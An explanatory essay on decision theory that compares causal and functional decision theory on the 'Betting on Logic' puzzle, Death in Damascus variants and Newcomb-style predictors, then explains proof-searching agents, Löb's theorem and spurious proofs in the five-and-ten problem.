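Decision theorists do use the comparison between −1 and −10, to test whether Bet 1 is *ratifiable*. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, credits the idea to Richard Jeffrey, who introduced it in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*. Schwarz, in *Back to ratificationism?*, calls an option ratifiable if it maximises expected utility on the supposition that the agent chooses it. The agent supposes that it has chosen the option, updates its beliefs accordingly, and checks whether the option still looks best.

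The result for each bet depends on what happens to P when the agent carries out the check:

| | Bet 1 is worth | Bet 2 is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Sure of taking Bet 1, P stays fixed | −1 | −10 |
| Sure of taking Bet 2, P stays fixed | 10 | 1 |
| Sure of taking either bet, P moves with the output | −1 | 1 |

If P is held fixed, Bet 1 is ratifiable and Bet 2 is not. An agent sure of taking Bet 1 believes that P is false and that Bet 2 would have lost 10, so it doesn't regret losing 1. An agent sure of taking Bet 2 believes that P is true and that it could have won 10 by taking Bet 1. If P changes with the output, Bet 2 is ratifiable and Bet 1 is not. An agent sure of taking Bet 2 values Bet 1 at −1, so it is happy with its choice, just as Fiona leaves the extra $1,000 even when she is almost certain that box B is full. An agent sure of taking Bet 1 values Bet 2 at 1, so it wants to switch.

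A causal decision theorist has good reason to care about the test. Schwarz assumes in *Decision problems without equilibria* that defenders of CDT should permit an act only if it is ratifiable. Some philosophers describe orthodox CDT as choosing by the credences an agent has before it starts to deliberate. Schwarz suggests calling this version "strawman CDT", since it would allow an agent to choose an act while knowing that some other act is certain to be better. Which credences the agent uses matters a great deal in problems where no option dominates, but it doesn't matter for the bets, because Bet 1 is better by 9 whatever the credences are.

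Being ratifiable is still not much of a recommendation by itself. Schwarz illustrates this with a version of an objection that Skyrms raised in 1984. An agent may open a black box, open a white box, or open neither and receive 1 cent. A nearly perfect predictor has filled the boxes according to her forecast:

| | Forecast: black | Forecast: white | Forecast: neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open black | $2 | $1,000 | $0 |
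| Open white | $1,000,000 | $1 | $0 |
| Open neither | $0.01 | $0.01 | $0.01 |

If the agent is sure it will open the black box, the white box almost certainly holds a million, and if it is sure it will open the white box, the black box almost certainly holds a thousand. Opening neither is the only one of the three acts that still looks best to an agent who is sure of choosing it. Yet an agent who opens either box gets at least a dollar, unless the predictor wrongly forecast that it would open neither. Schwarz thinks the agent should remain undecided between the two boxes. He notes that if states of indecision count as options, this one is ratifiable and better than opening neither. Indecision doesn't help in Betting on Logic, because if P is fixed, any inclination towards Bet 2 worsens the agent's prospects.

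### Death in Damascus

In 1978, Allan Gibbard and William Harper devised a problem in which no act is ratifiable if the state stays fixed. *Cheating Death in Damascus* adds a small cost to one option. Death tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Death chose his destination yesterday by predicting hers, his predictions are perfect, and he can't change his plans. If they are in the same city tomorrow, she dies. She values her life at $1,000.

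| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | $0 | $1,000 |
| Flee | $999 | −$1 |

Suppose she follows CDT. Whichever action she is sure she will take, the other looks better. If she is sure that she will stay, she is also sure that Death will be in Damascus, so fleeing looks $999 better. If she is sure that she will flee, she is also sure that Death will be in Aleppo, so staying looks $1,001 better.

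In James Joyce's version of CDT, she deliberates in stages, on the same model from Skyrms that Fusco uses. Suppose she starts 90% confident that she will stay, and so 90% confident that Death will be in Damascus. Staying is worth 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, and fleeing is worth 0.9 × 999 − 0.1 × 1 = 899, so she becomes more inclined to flee. That makes her more confident that Death is in Aleppo, which reduces the advantage of fleeing. If q is her credence that she will stay, staying is worth 1,000(1 − q) and fleeing is worth 1,000q − 1. She stops deliberating when the two values are equal, at q = 0.5005.

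Joyce holds that she may then go to either city. Frank Arntzenius, who has a similar account, holds that CDT tells her only what to believe at this point. At q = 0.5005 both options are worth $499.50 to her, although she knows that she will get either nothing or −$1. These values come from the two cells of the table in which she survives, neither of which can occur. If she picks a city by a mental coin toss that Death can also predict, she pays $1 to die in Aleppo just under half the time.

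An FDT agent compares the possible outputs of her decision function. If it outputs "stay", Death goes to Damascus and she gets $0. If it outputs "flee", Death goes to Aleppo and she gets −$1, so she stays. Her confidence about what she will do does not affect either value, so she does not cycle between staying and fleeing.

Schwarz finds a further difficulty for CDT when the agent compares her options with her present state of mind. In his version, fleeing carries no penalty, death has a utility of −10 and survival has a utility of 0. On Skyrms's account, being undecided is worth the average value of the options, here −5, so an evenly undecided agent has no reason to prefer either city. But if Death can also foresee how her indecision will end, she is sure to die, and being undecided is worth −10. With Death's location held fixed, each city still offers a 50% chance of survival and is worth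 −5. Both cities therefore look better than remaining undecided, and as soon as she chooses one, the other looks better still.

Schwarz isn't sure what CDT should recommend here. He considers that every choice may be irrational, that decision theory may give no answer, that what is permissible may be indeterminate, or that some backup rule may be needed. The case is difficult partly because Death's foresight counts in the value of the agent's present state but not in the value of the cities. The agent who compared −1 with −4.5 made a similarly mismatched comparison. An FDT agent avoids both mismatches by letting the prediction vary with each output.

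Death in Damascus does not show that this is the right way to compare options, since FDT saves the agent only $1. More is at stake in Arif Ahmed's variant, Random Coin, in which fleeing is free and the agent can pay $1 for a coin whose toss Death can't predict better than chance. If she buys it and lets it choose her city, she has a 50% chance of survival, so buying it is worth $499. With Death's location fixed, staying and fleeing are worth $1,000 between them, so one of them is always worth at least $500, and CDT advises against the coin. If Death's location varies with the output, staying and fleeing are both worth nothing and the coin is still worth $499, so buying it is better. It is hard to believe that she should keep her dollar and face certain death, and Levinstein and Soares expect that even committed causal decision theorists would buy the coin.

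Unlike the coin, however, Bet 2 is a dominated option if P stays fixed. Levinstein and Soares's Death on Olympus case is a closer match. In it, travel to Aleppo is free, and the agent can pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus as a third option. Surviving is worth $1,000 anywhere, but dying on Olympus gets her a conversation with the gods worth $1,501. Climbing therefore nets her $500 if Death is there and −$1 if he is not.

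| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Both cities are better than Olympus in every column, so CDT rules out the climb, and CDT agents die in one of the cities with nothing. An FDT agent compares only the three cells on the diagonal, since no others can occur, and climbs for $500. Like Bet 2, Olympus is worse in every state but pays more than any alternative the agent could actually bring about. A committed two-boxer can reply that Death gives worse options to people who would stay in the cities, as the predictor does to people who take both boxes. The case makes this reply harder to accept but doesn't refute it.

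In an exchange published by MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares worked on FDT, an anonymous reader questioned Soares about Death in Damascus. The reader suspected that the problem was inconsistent, because an agent with correct beliefs about what she will do could never choose the best response to them. Soares answered that this is true only if "best response" is defined by CDT's suppositions. Under FDT's suppositions, staying in Damascus is the best response to believing that one will stay. He responded similarly to the complaint that the problem makes agents reason about impossible situations. A deterministic algorithm takes only one of its possible actions, so evaluating the others always involves supposing something that cannot happen.

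This weakens an argument that both sides can make in Betting on Logic. A defender of Bet 2 can object that the −10 is impossible, but for an agent that in fact outputs Bet 2, the −1 is impossible too. Some other program could still receive −1 by outputting Bet 1, whereas no program could receive −10. Soares thinks the question is which impossibilities an agent should imagine, and for the bets that means deciding whether P changes when the agent imagines a different output.

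## What changes along with the agent's output, and what stays fixed?

When an FDT agent imagines making a different bet, P changes only if it subjunctively depends on the agent's output. The answer to the puzzle therefore depends on what counts as subjunctively dependent on that output.

### Systems that compute the same function

Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. They argue that two calculators can agree without a common cause. Any two calculators on Earth share a good deal of history, but someone might find two working calculators on different sides of the universe and suspect that humans and aliens had discovered arithmetic independently, and the displays would still agree. Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on what a mathematical function ultimately is.

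A predictor's forecast can depend on the agent's function even if she doesn't run that function as a twin does. An accurate mental model of the agent is in effect a twin inside her mind. If her model is imperfect, or the agent is partly random, the dependence is weaker but doesn't disappear. Similarly, one calculator's display is good evidence of what another will show for the same calculation, even though a cosmic ray might have hit either of them.

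The relation excludes mere correlations, and Yudkowsky and Soares's cosmic ray problem shows why an agent would want to ignore them. An agent can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and she then needs a hospital check-up that costs $1,000. Suppose Eve, the EDT agent, almost always takes the $1. She then takes the $100 only when a ray has hit her, so taking it would be evidence that she faces a $1,000 bill, and she sticks with the $1. Fiona, the FDT agent, takes the $100 because her function's output doesn't affect cosmic rays.

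P fits the definition awkwardly, because a theorem of PA is not a physical system and doesn't compute anything. A machine that searches for the theorem does fit. Suppose Bob settles the bet with a machine that lists PA's proofs one by one until it finds a proof that the agent's program outputs "Bet 1" or a proof that it outputs "Bet 2", and then prints the name of that bet. As long as PA is consistent, the machine always prints what the program outputs, so it computes the same function as the program. According to *Cheating Death in Damascus*, everything that computes a function changes together in the scenarios an FDT agent imagines, so the printout changes along with the agent's bet. It would be strange if the printout changed while P, the fact it correctly reports, stayed the same.

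### Axioms and theorems

FDT's defenders agree with the critic that the agent has no more control over the axioms of PA than it has over the laws of nature under CDT. But they say that what the axioms prove about a program depends on the program. The same axioms prove that one program outputs "Bet 1" and that another outputs "Bet 2". If the agent had chosen differently, it would have been running a different program, and PA would have proved something different about its output.

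This reply has a gap, because imagining a different program changes P only if P means "PA proves that whatever program the agent is running outputs Bet 2". If Bob instead writes the agent's whole source code into P, then P is about that code, and PA would prove the same things about it even if the agent ran a different program. In any case, Yudkowsky and Soares's FDT agent asks what would happen if this very decision process reached a different conclusion, and they explicitly contrast this with asking what would happen if she used a different process.

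The defender therefore has to suppose that the same code gives a different output. The axioms, the rules of logic and the code together determine the output, so this means supposing that some fact of arithmetic is different, and the two sides disagree about which. The defender keeps the general fact that PA proves the output of every program that stops, and lets the proof change along with the output. On this view, some step in the program's run has a different result. The critic keeps every theorem of PA and gives up that general fact, so that PA proves "Bet 2" about a program that outputs "Bet 1". Causal decision theorists similarly have to choose where to put the small miracle that lets someone act differently.

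In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill quotes Yudkowsky and Soares, who recommend imagining a different output in worlds where "logical, mathematical, nomic, causal, etc. constraints are otherwise respected" ("nomic" means concerning the laws of nature). This doesn't settle the dispute, because the defender can count the link between programs and proofs as such a constraint, and the critic can count each theorem as one.

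The defender still seems to have the better case. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem fills box B if and only if she finds a proof in PA that Fiona's program takes one box. If the theorems stay fixed when Fiona imagines another output, the contents of box B stay fixed too, so under FDT she should take both boxes. Yet under FDT she should take one box when the predictor relies on a model of her that is right only 99% of the time. A critic who accepts this result and counts it against FDT would need a reason to treat a proof differently from a simulation, and a proof of what a program outputs can be little more than a simulation written out line by line.

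Causal arrows have a direction, and Yudkowsky and Soares credit Pearl with a compelling account of how to find it by observation and experiment. They admit that logical dependence has no such account yet. In the bets, the output and the truth value of P each determine the other. The comparison with CDT doesn't justify calling either one "upstream" of the other, because it doesn't show that dependence in arithmetic has a direction.

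### Where the logical node goes

People who discuss FDT often use the term *logical nodes* for the variables in an agent's diagram that stand for mathematical facts. One of them is F, the output of the agent's own decision function. The recommendation depends on how F connects to P:

| Diagram | P when the agent sets F | Value of Bet 1 | Value of Bet 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow from F to P | True if F is "Bet 2", false if F is "Bet 1" | −1 | 1 |
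| No arrow between F and P | Keeps probability p | 11p − 1 | 11p − 10 |
| Arrow from P to F | Keeps probability p | 11p − 1 | 11p − 10 |

If F is above P, the agent never considers a case where it takes Bet 1 but PA proves that it takes Bet 2, and it chooses Bet 2. If F is below P, the diagram links the two perfectly, but setting F cuts the arrows into F. An agent that thinks it outputs "Bet 1" *because* of what PA proves will therefore take Bet 1 and lose 1, even though it knows that P always matches its output.

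One could also add a node for the program's source code, with arrows to both F and P. Setting F would then not change P, while setting the source code would change both. With this diagram, the agent could make either bet, depending on which node it treats as its choice.

A critic can object that if the agent chooses where to place the nodes, FDT can recommend anything. Some defenders admit that they place logical nodes by common sense rather than by a systematic rule. They even hold that what counts as upstream depends on the question, because it depends on what one imagines causing the change. But they reply that a theory can be vague without allowing every answer.

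The charge is too strong if taken literally. Suppose Bob offers a third bet that loses 2 whether or not P is true. No diagram can make FDT recommend it, because Bet 1 never loses more than 1. In general, FDT can't recommend an option whose best payoff is lower than another option's worst. This limit is weak, though, and doesn't rule out Bet 2, whose best payoff of 1 is higher than Bet 1's worst of −1.

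Consistency across problems is a stronger limit. An agent who draws an arrow from F to everything that correlates with its act will refrain from smoking in the smoking lesion problem, and one who draws an arrow only to its own act will take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. FDT's usual verdicts require an arrow to the forecast and none to the lesion. The rule about computing the same function gives both results, and someone who wants FDT to recommend Bet 1 has to explain why that rule covers a forecast but not a proof. The charge has more force where it isn't clear whether two things compute the same function.

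Yudkowsky and Soares designed FDT for problems in which the state changes with the output. Only the dominance argument needs to assume that the decision doesn't influence whether P is true. One participant in the discussion of *betting on logic*, a forum post on the puzzle, attributes this assumption to FDT itself and therefore says that FDT doesn't apply to the puzzle.

### Partial dependence

Suppose P matches the agent's output with probability q, whichever bet it outputs. Bet 1 then loses 1 with probability q and wins 10 otherwise, while Bet 2 wins 1 with probability q and loses 10 otherwise:

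- Bet 1 is worth −q + 10(1 − q) = 10 − 11q.
- Bet 2 is worth q − 10(1 − q) = 11q − 10.

Both bets are worth 0 when q is 10/11 (about 0.91), and Bet 2 is better when q is higher. At q = 0.99, Bet 2 is worth 0.89 and Bet 1 is worth −0.89. At q = 0.85, Bet 1 is worth 0.65 and Bet 2 is worth −0.65. If the match is more reliable for one bet than for the other, the average of the two probabilities has to exceed 10/11 for Bet 2 to be better.

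In the original puzzle, q is 1 if P depends on the output at all. It would be lower if, for example, P concerned an older version of the agent's program or the agent's hardware sometimes placed the wrong bet. In Newcomb's problem, the corresponding threshold is only 50.05% when the predictor is equally accurate about both choices.

The earlier threshold of 9/11, for an agent unsure whether P depends on its output, is consistent with this one. If the agent has credence g that P depends on its output, and otherwise gives P even odds, then P matches its output with probability g + (1 − g)/2, which is 10/11 when g is 9/11.

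An EDT agent can use the observed match rate as q, but for an FDT agent, q has to measure how well P would match if her output were different. That rate may be lower than the observed one.

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) has a rule that allows for imperfect copies. An FDT agent updates her beliefs about the outputs of decision functions that correlate with her own, and then about whatever those functions control. This seems reasonable for near-copies, but it moves FDT closer to EDT. Two unrelated functions might have agreed so far by chance, and an FDT agent should ignore that agreement for the same reason as in the case of the two pink calculators.

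### Predictors that rely on nationality

MacAskill argues that most predictors would not run the agent's algorithm or anything like it. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, a predictor might only check where people come from. She might instead know how the agent behaved in the past, or have painted the transparent box the agent's favourite colour. On the most natural reading, he says, FDT treats all of these as mere correlations and recommends two boxes, so it gives the answer its proponents wanted in only a small minority of Newcomb problems.

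*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) accepts that FDT recommends taking both boxes against the nationality predictor, and argues that this is correct because the agent's decision procedure has no influence on the forecast. That seems right, since taking both boxes doesn't change a Scot's nationality. The predictor will still have filled box B, and the Scot leaves with $1,001,000.

MacAskill anticipates this reply, which Abram Demski, who researches such theories, had suggested to him. He says that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor made her forecast. This is a fair point about people who one-box because one-boxers get rich. But the argument that one-boxers get rich is weaker here than it looks, because although Scots leave richer than the English, Scots who take both boxes leave richer than Scots who take one.

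Demski also thinks the nationality case may involve some dependence. In a comment on MacAskill's draft, he imagines that 10% of Scots choose as they do partly because they grew up with a particular fairy tale. If one of these Scots imagines deciding differently, perhaps she should imagine the rest of the 10% deciding differently too.

Whether this matters depends on how the predictor uses the information. If she picks a Scot at random and fills box B if that person takes one box, the agent's output changes the probability of a full box by 0.1. That change is worth $100,000, so the agent should give up the $1,000. But if the predictor goes by the majority, and 70% or 80% of Scots take one box depending on what the fairy-tale readers do, the box is full either way and the agent should take both boxes. In Bob's bets, a change of 0.1 in the probability of P is worth only 1.1, much less than the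 9 the agent gives up by taking Bet 2.

A predictor may instead rely on past behaviour. Suppose she has watched the agent play 100 earlier games and predicts one-boxing if the agent took one box in more than half of them. She has no model of the agent's decision function, but her forecast still depends on it because the earlier choices were its outputs. If the function always outputs "one box", she fills box B, and if it always outputs "both boxes", she leaves it empty. An agent who knows her method can do better than always taking one box. If it takes one box in just over half the games and both boxes in the rest, box B is always full and the agent's average winnings approach $1,000,500.

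MacAskill also objects that FDT's recommendations change too abruptly. He imagines something like the smoking lesion that determines both whether people take one box and whether box B is full, then makes it gradually more complicated until it resembles a predictor. At some point, a tiny physical change must switch FDT's recommendation from two boxes to one. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* replies that it doesn't matter how much the process resembles an agent. Even if a person inspects the lesion and fills the box accordingly, the forecast depends on the lesion, and FDT still recommends two boxes.

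Demski replies that every theory that maximises expected utility has such switches. If one act is worth 0.999 and another is worth 1, a tiny change can reverse the recommendation. This is a good answer if dependence comes in degrees, because the values of the options then change gradually even though the choice flips at a threshold, as it does at 10/11 for the bets. But if a process either computes the agent's function or doesn't, the values jump too, and MacAskill's objection still applies.

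### Changing the source code

On a different test, a forecast depends on an agent to the extent that it relies on correlations that would still hold if someone chose different source code for the agent. Suppose a designer writes the agent's program before the predictor makes her forecast. Suppose also that 99% of brown-eyed people take one box, 99% of blue-eyed people take both, and the predictor looks only at eye colour. The designer should write a program that takes both boxes, because the forecast will be the same whatever the program does. If the predictor instead infers the program from its behaviour, the designer's choice changes the forecast, and a program that takes one box earns more.

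This test avoids impossible suppositions. A designer can use CDT to choose between two programs, so nobody has to imagine one program giving two outputs. The test also seems to give the right answers about lesions and predictors.

The answer in Betting on Logic depends on how Bob words P. If P is about whichever program the designer installs, installing one that outputs "Bet 2" wins 1 and installing one that outputs "Bet 1" loses 1. But if P contains the text of one particular program, the designer can't change what PA proves about that text, so she should install a program that takes Bet 1, whether P is true or false. If the program in P outputs "Bet 2", she wins the 10 that no agent can win in the original puzzle, but only because the program she installs is not the one P is about.

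Unlike the designer, an agent facing the bets already has its code and is deciding what that code outputs. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant of FDT in which the agent asks what would happen if it used some other decision function, and then copies the best one. They conclude that this doesn't help. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts the output of the agent's actual function. To keep the forecast in line with the choice, the agent would have to imagine the predictor forecasting as if the actual function behaved like the substitute, so it would still be imagining a function behaving differently from how it does.

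### Is there a fact about which algorithm a system runs?

MacAskill's most general objection is that nothing in a physical system settles which algorithm it is running. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one would not. If the sign has its usual meaning, the foreign calculator works out the answer and then reverses its sign, so it runs a different algorithm. If people in that country use the sign the other way round, it runs the same algorithm in a different notation. He thinks no deeper fact determines which description is correct. Whether a predictor has run the agent's algorithm would likewise depend on how one chose to interpret the predictor's simulation.

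*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* answers that the two calculators run different algorithms but depend on the same function. Both compute the sum, and the foreign one then changes the sign, whatever its users take the sign to mean. This is a good reply to the example, because FDT only needs one thing to depend on another, not the two to be identical.

MacAskill has a second worry that this reply doesn't address. Most accounts of computation match the physical states of a system to the steps of an algorithm, and there may be many ways to match them. Under one of these matchings, some aspect of the US economy might happen to run the agent's algorithm. The agent would then have to imagine the economy changing along with its choice of boxes.

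Demski calls this a big challenge for FDT, and says that a successful account of algorithms must rule out such matches. But he argues that the difficulty isn't unique to FDT, because physics is itself mathematical, so a CDT agent who imagines a different physical event may also have to imagine a different mathematical fact. He also suggests that the dependence might be subjective, like the probabilities in a decision problem, which a Bayesian doesn't expect to find in the world. That would make the indeterminacy less peculiar, but it would also mean giving up on an objective answer about which bet is right.

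Betting on Logic largely avoids this objection. The agent is a program by stipulation, and P contains a definite coding of that program as a number, so nobody has to decide whether Bob's pocket or the economy is running it.

### Pragmatic FDT

Stuart Armstrong's *pragmatic FDT*, from 2026, tries to do without a general account of when two systems run the same algorithm. The agent proceeds in four steps:

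1. It works out what CDT recommends and how much utility to expect from it. This is the default.
2. It searches for processes in the world that probably match its own decision process, once one relabels the inputs and outputs.
3. For each match, it finds the choice that would be best if the matching process chose correspondingly. It weights this value by the probability that the match is real, and otherwise assumes that the world behaves as CDT supposes.
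4. If the best result beats the default, it acts on that match. If no result does, it follows CDT.

The agent finds matches with the methods people already use to judge whether two programs do the same thing. A copy of the agent is the easiest case. Two sorting programs with different code also match, because they turn the same lists into the same results. If the agent can't see inside a process, it can try many inputs and look for one on which the process and the agent give different outputs. A match can be partial, and it matters only if the agent can gain by using it.

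MacAskill's two calculators match once we relabel the minus sign, so we needn't decide whether they run the same algorithm. Nobody has found a match between a person's decisions and the US economy that the person could use. The agent takes both boxes against the nationality predictor because its choice doesn't determine its nationality. Armstrong accepts that the recommendation can switch abruptly as a predictor improves, and says it should, because the switch happens at the point where a usable match appears.

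The drawback is that different agents may reasonably reach different decisions in the same problem, because some are better at finding matches. An agent that finds none behaves like a CDT agent, even if a match exists.

In Betting on Logic, the obvious candidate for something that changes along with the agent's output is the result of Bob's machine that searches for proofs. The machine and the agent's program always give the same result, as two different sorting programs do, so pragmatic FDT should treat them as matching. It should do so even though they work very differently and someone might object that searching for proofs about a program is not the same as running it.

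Whether the agent then takes Bet 2 depends on how it calculates the default's value. CDT recommends Bet 1, which is worth 11p − 1 to an agent with credence p in P. Suppose the agent realises that P will be false if it falls back on Bet 1. Then p is 0 and the default is worth −1. If g is the probability that the match is real, Bet 2 is worth g − 10(1 − g) = 11g − 10, which is more than the default if g is above 9/11.

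Now suppose the agent hasn't worked this out and gives P a probability of 0.5. The default, Bet 1, then appears to be worth 4.5. Bet 2 is worth only 1 even if the agent is certain of the match, so it keeps the default and loses 1. With a certain match, it makes this mistake whenever it gives P a probability above 2/11. The mistake arises because the agent lets P change with its output when valuing Bet 2 but not when valuing Bet 1. To avoid it, the agent should value Bet 1 under the match too, at −1, before comparing the bets.

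## How does an agent that searches for proofs put a value on each choice?

An agent can also value its options without drawing a diagram or looking for copies of itself, if it can prove what each output leads to. Vladimir Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov designed an early agent of this kind, which Slepnev describes in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. (UDT is updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT.) In their set-up, the world is a program that computes a payoff, and the agent is a smaller program that the world program runs. Newcomb's problem then looks like this:

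```
world():
    box_A = 1,000
    box_B = 1,000,000 if agent() = "one box", otherwise 0
    return box_B if agent() = "one box", otherwise box_A + box_B
```

The world program runs the agent once to make the forecast and once more to make the choice. The agent has the source code of both programs, and it gets its own through a standard programming trick called quining. It looks for proofs in PA about what the two programs do. It can't run the world program to find out, because the world program would run the agent, which would run the world program again, and so on without end.

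Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, give an algorithm for such an agent that fits in a few lines:

```
agent():
    for each payoff u, from highest to lowest:
        for each output a:
            if PA proves "if agent() = a, then world() = u":
                return a
    return the first output on the list
```

In Newcomb's problem, the agent starts with the highest payoff in the table, 1,001,000. It looks for a proof that one-boxing pays this much, then for a proof that two-boxing does, and finds neither. It moves on to 1,000,000. If "one box" replaces agent() throughout the world program, the program returns 1,000,000. PA can prove this, so the agent finds a proof that one-boxing pays 1,000,000 and takes one box. It stops before reaching the proof that two-boxing pays 1,000.

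The agent needs a separate proof for each conditional. Each proof uses the same output for the forecast and for the choice, so box B is full in the proof about one-boxing and empty in the proof about two-boxing. The agent therefore evaluates each output separately and compares the results. It never starts from one choice and imagines switching to another, so it has no current expectation to compare with, and it holds no state fixed.

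Soares and Fallenstein also run the algorithm on a prisoner's dilemma against an identical program. The payoffs are 3 for exploiting the other player, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. The agent finds no proof that either output yields 3, because the other program always makes the same choice. It then looks for a proof that an output yields 2, finds one for cooperation, and cooperates. The agent doesn't need to be told where its copy is, because any proof about the payoff has to work through the whole world program and so takes account of every copy in it.

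The agent needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that tells whether any given program ever stops. No ordinary program can always tell whether a statement has a proof in PA, since a search that has found nothing so far might succeed later. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best choice, not give a practical method for finding it. They are more concerned that the algorithm needs a proof of a definite payoff. It cannot weigh probabilities, and PA may be too weak to prove what the payoff is if other agents in the world are searching for proofs about this one.

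### Spurious proofs

The agent's conditionals are weaker than "if" sentences in ordinary English. In logic, "if X, then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false. If the agent doesn't output a, then "if the agent outputs a, the payoff is u" is true for every u. If PA can prove that the agent doesn't output a, it can prove all of these conditionals.

Soares and Fallenstein show how this can make the algorithm give a wrong answer when it evaluates a different program. In their example, the available outputs are High, Med and Low, which pay 3, 2 and 1, and the program always outputs Low. PA proves that the program doesn't output Med, so it also proves that if the program outputs Med, the payoff is 3. If the algorithm tests Med before High, it reports that Med is the best output.

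An agent can fall into the same trap when it reasons about itself. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate this with the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. Their agent doesn't test payoffs from the highest down:

```
world():
    return agent()

agent():
    spend a long time looking for proofs of
        "if agent() = 5 then world() = x,
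         and if agent() = 10 then world() = y"
    if a proof turns up with x > y: return 5
    otherwise: return 10
```

If the agent searches for long enough, it always takes the 5 rather than the 10, although one would expect it to find no proof that 5 is better. This result follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

### Löb's theorem

Write □X for "PA proves X". Löb's theorem says that if PA proves "if PA proves X, then X is true", then PA proves X. In symbols:

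□(□X → X) → □X

Löb was answering a question from another logician, Leon Henkin, about whether a sentence that asserts its own provability is provable. The theorem shows that it is. PA proves □X → X only when it also proves X, and an article in Inference explains why this is surprising. If the axioms are sound, meaning that everything they prove is true, then □X → X is true for every X, so one might expect PA to prove every such statement.

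The proof relies on three facts about □. According to *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter on mathematical logic, David Hilbert and Paul Bernays first stated such conditions in a 1939 textbook and Löb streamlined them:

- If PA proves X, then PA proves □X.
- PA proves □(X → Y) → (□X → □Y).
- PA proves □X → □□X.

It also needs a self-referring sentence C, which PA proves equivalent to □C → X. In effect, C is "if this sentence is provable, then X". Suppose PA proves □X → X.

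1. PA proves C → (□C → X), so by the first two facts it proves □C → (□□C → □X).
2. By the third fact, it proves □C → □□C, and therefore □C → □X.
3. Since it also proves □X → X, it proves □C → X.
4. This is equivalent to C, so PA proves C, and by the first fact it proves □C.
5. From □C and □C → X, it proves X.

Almost all of this also applies outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) applies Löb's theorem to standard logics of knowledge and belief, and finds that they become inconsistent once agents can form self-referring sentences. A logic of knowledge normally assumes that whatever an agent knows is true. If □ means "the agent knows", that assumption is □X → X for every X. Löb's theorem then makes every X provable, including contradictions.

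For the five-and-ten agent, let X be the statement "if the agent takes 5, the payoff is 5, and if the agent takes 10, the payoff is 0".

1. Suppose PA proves X.
2. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof. Since 5 is more than 0, it takes the 5.
3. The payoff is then 5, so the first half of X is true.
4. The agent doesn't take the 10, so the second half of X is true as well, because its if-clause is false.
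5. So if PA proves X, then X is true.

These steps use nothing but the source code of the two programs, so PA can carry them out. It therefore proves □X → X, and by Löb's theorem it proves X. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5. (Because this agent stops searching eventually, a strict argument needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which logicians have also proved.)

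Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. The agent takes the 5 because it can prove that the 10 would pay nothing, and it can prove this because it takes the 5. The proof contains no mistake, and X is true, so thinking for longer won't help. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* credits Benja Fallenstein with first seeing that such proofs were a problem for these agents. In it, Slepnev constructs a program that accepts a proof from outside, checks it, and acts on it if it is a valid proof that some action is best. A malicious supplier can give the program a valid proof in favour of a bad action, so checking offers no protection.

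Demski and Garrabrant admit that their example is slightly rigged, since the agent takes the 10 by default and needs a proof only to take the 5. An agent that treats the two bills more equally might act on the first proof it finds about what both bills pay. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the 10, because the world program is simple and the legitimate proof is very short. But one can rewrite the world program to reach the same payoffs through a long, tangled calculation. A spurious proof may then be shorter than the legitimate one, because only the legitimate proof has to follow the calculation.

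Giving the agent some doubt about its own action often doesn't help either. Demski and Garrabrant point out that if the agent is 95% sure it faces a five-and-ten problem, the usual argument can still hold within that 95%. Doubt about its hardware would at least give every action some probability, but the agent would then judge an unusual action by what happens when its circuits fail.

### Testing the highest payoff first

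Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm takes the 10. It starts with the payoff of 10 and first looks for a proof that taking the 5 yields 10. If PA proved this, the agent would take the 5 and get 5, making the proved statement false, so no such proof exists if PA is sound. The agent then looks for a proof that taking the 10 yields 10, finds one by reading the world program, and takes the 10. It would look for a proof that taking the 10 yields 0 only after trying the payoffs of 10 and 5.

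The order works because the agent always takes the output that its latest proof is about. This makes the if-clause of the proved conditional true. If PA is sound, the then-clause is also true, and the agent receives the payoff it proved. Demski and Garrabrant's agent, by contrast, takes the 5 because of a conditional about the 10, and taking the 5 makes that conditional vacuous. The same reasoning shows why there was no proof in Newcomb's problem that either choice pays 1,001,000, since the agent would have acted on the proof and received some other amount.

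A spurious proof about some other output might still keep the agent from its best option. Soares and Fallenstein rule this out with an argument from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. Suppose PA proves that the agent doesn't output a. Then PA proves that if the agent outputs a, it gets the highest payoff on the list, since a false if-clause implies anything. The agent must stop in its first round of tests, but it can't stop at a, because PA has proved that it doesn't output a. So it stops at some other output with a proof of the highest payoff, and gets that payoff. The agent therefore gets the highest payoff on the list if PA proves that it doesn't output some action. If PA doesn't prove this for any action, none of the proofs are vacuous in this way.

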